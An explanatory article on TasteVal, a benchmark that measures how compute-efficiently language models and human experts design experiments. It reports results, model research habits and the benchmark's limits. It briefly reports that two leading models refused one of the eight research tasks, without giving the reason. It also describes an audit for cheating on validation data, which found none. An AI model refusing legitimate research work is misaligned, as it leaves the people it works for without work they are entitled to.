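Running the chosen experiments shows how good they were without anyone judging them on paper. *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn released in October 2026, does this for 20 language models and 24 human experts. Each gets a research problem and a fixed amount of compute, chooses experiments in sequence, and tries to reach the best possible score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the compute.

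They define experimental research taste as the ability to design experiments for a given problem and draw the right conclusions from the results. They measure it in compute because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had already described research taste as a multiplier on compute.

### A fixed agent writes the code

The tested model or person, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU) and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a model or a person. Its instructions tell it not to fill in important missing details, run unrequested variants, or comment on what the results mean.

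Another language model first checks each description and rejects any that specify the code itself or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. A similar monitor checks the Coder's reports for research advice and leaked test scores.

The Researcher can search the web, read the training data and see how each solution scores on a validation set, which is data for checking progress. The final result depends on a separate test set, and the Researcher can't see its scores on that set. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking between experiments doesn't count towards the 40 hours unless the GPU is busy.

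The experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They made 24 attempts at eight tasks, so each baseline is the best of three attempts on average. Each model's score is the average of its six attempts per task, which makes the comparison harder on the models than a comparison with a typical expert would be.

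### A sample task and its first experiment

The eight tasks are private to keep them out of models' training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average loss on cleaner text in the same languages, where a lower loss means better predictions.

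Each language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher can delete words or lines, repeat documents, reorder them and adjust settings such as the learning rate, but it can't add or translate text.

In the published exchange, the Researcher first asks for a baseline with an equal share of each language, no filtering and default settings. Each share is about 55.5 million tokens, so the Coder has to go through the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher also asks for the loss for each language and the number of repeats. After the monitor approves the description, the Coder selects the data, trains and scores the model, and returns the results.

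This is a sensible start, because later experiments can each change one thing. If the next one removes menus and spam but keeps the equal shares, the change in loss measures the effect of the filter. The script fixes the random seed for training, so repeating the same run would reveal little about chance variation. A careful Researcher could instead reshuffle the documents and train again.

But the scoring doesn't require a Researcher to change one thing at a time. A Researcher that changed the filter, the shares and the learning rate all at once would get the same score if the loss fell by the same amount.

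### How the compute multiplier works

The compute multiplier is the compute the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of compute and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. They count the whole budget for the weaker attempt, and the time until it first reached that score for the stronger one.

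| Invented example | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model ends higher; it passed the expert's final score after 20 hours | 40 / 20 | 2 |
| Model ends higher; it passed the expert's final score after 38 hours | 40 / 38 | 1.05 |
| Expert ends higher; they passed the model's final score after 10 hours | 10 / 40 | 0.25 |

Counting the whole budget can exaggerate a model's lead. Suppose the expert in the first row found their best solution after 25 hours and made no progress in the other 15. The model then reached that score only 1.25 times as fast, but it still gets a multiplier of 2. The rule is defensible, since the expert did spend those 15 hours looking for something better. It can also lower the multiplier of a model that stalls early and finishes behind the expert.

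A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean of its multipliers on each task, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Comparing a model directly with the expert doesn't measure how far the model exceeded the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4. They convert the results into expert units using models that they can compare with both references, so Opus 5.5's multiplier is partly indirect.

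Another reported measure, the performance multiplier, does not account for how quickly an attempt progressed. A weak starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's final score as 1. If the starting loss is 5.0, the expert's is 4.0 and the model's is 3.8, the model's performance multiplier is 1.2.

### The best model passed the best experts

The table gives results for some of the models, all at a high or maximum reasoning setting where they have one.

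| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
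| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring all the models on the other seven barely changed Opus 5.5's multiplier, which became 2.25. An automatic auditor found no cheating, such as training on the validation data, in the final submissions of the four best models.

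The intervals are wide mainly because results vary by task, sometimes by orders of magnitude. They also don't include uncertainty in the expert baseline. With about three experts per task and large differences between them, another group might have produced a noticeably higher or lower baseline. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 therefore understates the uncertainty about how Opus 5.5 compares with experts in general.

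An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models might do much better if they could spend as much as the experts.

Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with more reasoning, from 0.58 at its low setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another version, the model had to write 200,000 tokens before it could simply wait for an experiment to finish. On six tasks, this version was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum reasoning and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

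### Why compute efficiency sped up and final scores did not

Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and its growth rate has shown no significant change.

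These trends can be consistent because progress slows during an attempt. The table shows a hypothetical expert attempt and the multiplier a model would get if it finished at each of the expert's scores.

| Hours used by the expert | Expert's score so far | Multiplier of a model that ends at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

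Improving a model's final score from 0.80 to 0.90 doubles its compute multiplier, and so does the much smaller improvement from 0.97 to 1.00.

In the published results, the performance multiplier rose about 3.2-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the compute multiplier rose about ninefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier still rose about eightfold. Some of the acceleration in the compute multiplier may therefore come from models reaching the part of the curve where small gains take many hours, rather than from a sudden change in how they design experiments.

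The acceleration still matters to anyone short of GPUs, because the hours saved are real. It also doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with different references, dates and groups of models, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence for a change of pace was weakest when they dropped the two newest models, but 82% of the resampled datasets still showed one.

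### Experts measured the noise first

The transcripts suggest that models can beat experts on compute while being worse at some parts of experiment design. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs. Later, they ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

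Skipping the repeats can be reasonable if the goal is a high score. Suppose each run takes an hour and the loss typically varies by 0.01 between identical runs. Five repeats would use an eighth of the budget, and if the useful changes each lower the loss by 0.05, the Researcher wouldn't need them. Repeats would matter more once the remaining improvements had shrunk to about 0.01, because a Researcher that doesn't know how much identical runs vary could then easily build on a change that did nothing. They would also matter in a paper, where readers want to know whether a gain is real.

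Experts usually made one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. Bundling doesn't confound the results if each run changes only one thing, but the Researcher has to choose the later runs before seeing the first result and can't stop one bad run without cancelling the rest. Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6 experiments per attempt, mostly because of bugs, while the experts cancelled 5.4. The experts made 49 proposals per attempt and Fable 5.1 made 24, but because of bundling, these counts don't show who ran more training.

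Jaffe and Sherburn don't count how often each habit occurred or estimate how much harm it did. More thinking time may change some of the habits. When Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, along with conditions for stopping a run early. It also searched the literature more widely and cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt instead of 1.25.

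OpenAI's o1, an older model, typically ran hyperparameter sweeps on its first working solution and often failed to improve it much. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved their test score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### Winning solutions combined known methods

To see whether models were inventing anything, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A tuned submission follows an existing recipe with new settings. A composed one combines published components in a new way. A modified one changes the structure of at least one component, and an invented one contains a component not found in the literature.

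None of the 540 submissions was invented. Most submissions from attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from stronger attempts were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 30 submissions that Fable 5.0 labelled for each earlier model, at most one was modified. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of attempts, including failed ones, also found no inventions.

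An incomplete literature search would make too many submissions look invented, so it can't explain why none were labelled that way. The model that labelled them may have applied the definition too strictly, but it used the same classes for the experts' submissions. It labelled 20% of those as tuned, 72% as composed, 8% as modified and none as invented. On this evidence, the best models and the experts succeeded in much the same way, by choosing and combining existing methods. The tasks may also give little reason to try anything riskier with only 40 hours of computing.

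Jaffe and Sherburn see this as a reason progress could slow. If models have improved mainly by getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, they may stall on problems that need a new idea.

### Does the split between Researcher and Coder distort the score?

A Researcher that never sees the code may miss problems it would have noticed if it had written the code itself. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code, under the same computing budget. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it designed experiments for a separate Coder. The interval for the ratio of the two multipliers is 0.69 to 1.67, so the test rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

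When the model did everything itself, it ran about three times as many training runs but scored its solutions about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score. An attempt cost $101 instead of $190.

This comparison doesn't show whether the split was fair to the experts. On average, the monitor rejected 5.6 of an expert's descriptions per attempt and fewer than one from each of the leading models. About three quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The experts seem to have learned what the monitor required, because their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Rejections used no GPU time, so they should have had little direct effect on the multiplier. But they show that the setup requires describing an experiment completely to an agent that won't fill in missing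 details, a skill that human researchers may not have practised.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different Coder could change the multipliers. The Coder is a Claude model, as are four of the five best models in the main test, and a Claude model might write descriptions that another Claude model follows especially well. Repeating some attempts with a Coder from another company would show how much the multipliers change.

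### Taking away the metric

Real research problems rarely come with a validation score that closely predicts success. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that had no validation set, validation scores or scoring function. The Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it.

| Model | Multiplier with the metric | Multiplier without it |
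|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, so the table compares models without the metric with experts who had it. Experts would probably have slowed down too, so the results don't show whether models depend on a clear metric more than people do.

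Without the metric, the Researcher also has to decide how to measure progress, which is a large part of experiment design. In almost every attempt, both models built their own evaluation data. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. If the Researcher in the sample task held out training data, it would measure loss on raw web pages, while the real test uses filtered text, so a selection full of menus and spam might look better than it was.

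### Predicting the score of the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models forecast experiment results, a skill that can save compute. The test used 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. Models predicted each experiment's validation score from the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt.

The measure of error is

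scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores,

with a maximum of 2 for any one experiment. Suppose the earlier losses in an attempt were 4.20, 4.10 and 4.16. They changed by 0.10 and then by 0.06, or 0.08 on average. If the model predicts 4.05 and the result is 4.09, its scaled error is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5.

Forecasting each score by repeating the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment can produce different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this variation alone causes an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error is about halfway between this minimum and the error from repeating the last score. At the current pace, models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

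The models are probably somewhat closer to the real limit than this suggests. The reruns changed the training seed but reused the Coder's program, and two correct programs for the same description can score differently.

Average prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If better prediction had caused most of the recent gain in compute efficiency, error should have fallen faster. Models may instead have become better at thinking of useful changes or at deciding what to do after a disappointing result. The test also covers only experiments that someone chose to run, so it doesn't measure how well a model would predict the results of experiments it rejected.

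### Is a high score evidence of good experiment design?

A high score is strong evidence of skill at one kind of experiment design. Opus 5.5 had to decide which changes to try, in what order, and when to give up on them. The Coder then ran its choices, so writing fluent plans would not have been enough to score well.

But choosing changes that raise a score is different from finding out why they raised it. In the distraction filter example, a Researcher could go from 60% to 70% without running the random-drop control. That control uses compute and doesn't raise the score by itself, so the Researcher would get no direct credit for it on *TasteVal*.

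The control could still help later. If the gain comes mostly from shorter inputs, the Researcher might try cutting more passages, or switch to a simpler filter and use its remaining compute elsewhere. An attempt includes more than 20 experiments, so understanding one result can help the Researcher choose the next experiment. The score therefore probably rewards some explanatory experiments, but only to the extent that they lead to improvements within 40 hours. By contrast, when agents had to name the causes in simulated systems, some models did badly because they ran no controlled experiments.

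The quick feedback also makes trial and error unusually effective. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and every experiment fits on a single GPU. At a leading lab, one training run can use far more compute than a whole attempt, so a poor choice wastes much more. Jaffe and Sherburn agree that this may make models look better than they would in frontier research. They rated their tasks at 7.5 on a 16-factor scale of messiness, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set from the evaluation group METR. But they did the rating themselves, and they note that some of the factors their tasks lack are among the most important.

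Models seem to do worse at judgments when there is no score to improve. In a test by Baig and colleagues, models were worse than other researchers at predicting which safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. That test used different models and measured agreement with opinions, so its result doesn't conflict with *TasteVal*'s. But the multiplier of 2.30 may not apply to choosing which problems are worth studying, which *TasteVal* doesn't test.

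Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach a lower estimate using a different method. They took a forecasting model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories that fitted METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the median case, AI research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median researcher. They inferred this from the overall pace of research, and it depends on their model's assumptions. Lifland, Halstead and their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also supported the design of *TasteVal*, so the estimate isn't entirely independent of it.

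When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an earlier version of the same forecasting model, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their eight tasks, and that the parts they didn't measure improve equally fast.

Keeping the tasks private protects the benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which research skills the tasks test. A Researcher could succeed by quickly trying many sensible changes if most of them help, but it would need controls and repeats if many results are misleading. The published sample suggests that the benchmark has both kinds of task, since filtering web text is an obvious idea but dividing the budget between nine unequal languages is not.

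A small addition could test understanding directly. After each attempt, the Researcher would list the main components of its best solution and predict how much the score would fall without each one. The Coder already saves enough code to reproduce every submission, so it could remove the components one at a time and measure the actual drops over several seeds. A Researcher that had added changes without learning what they did should predict these drops badly, even if its solution had the highest score.
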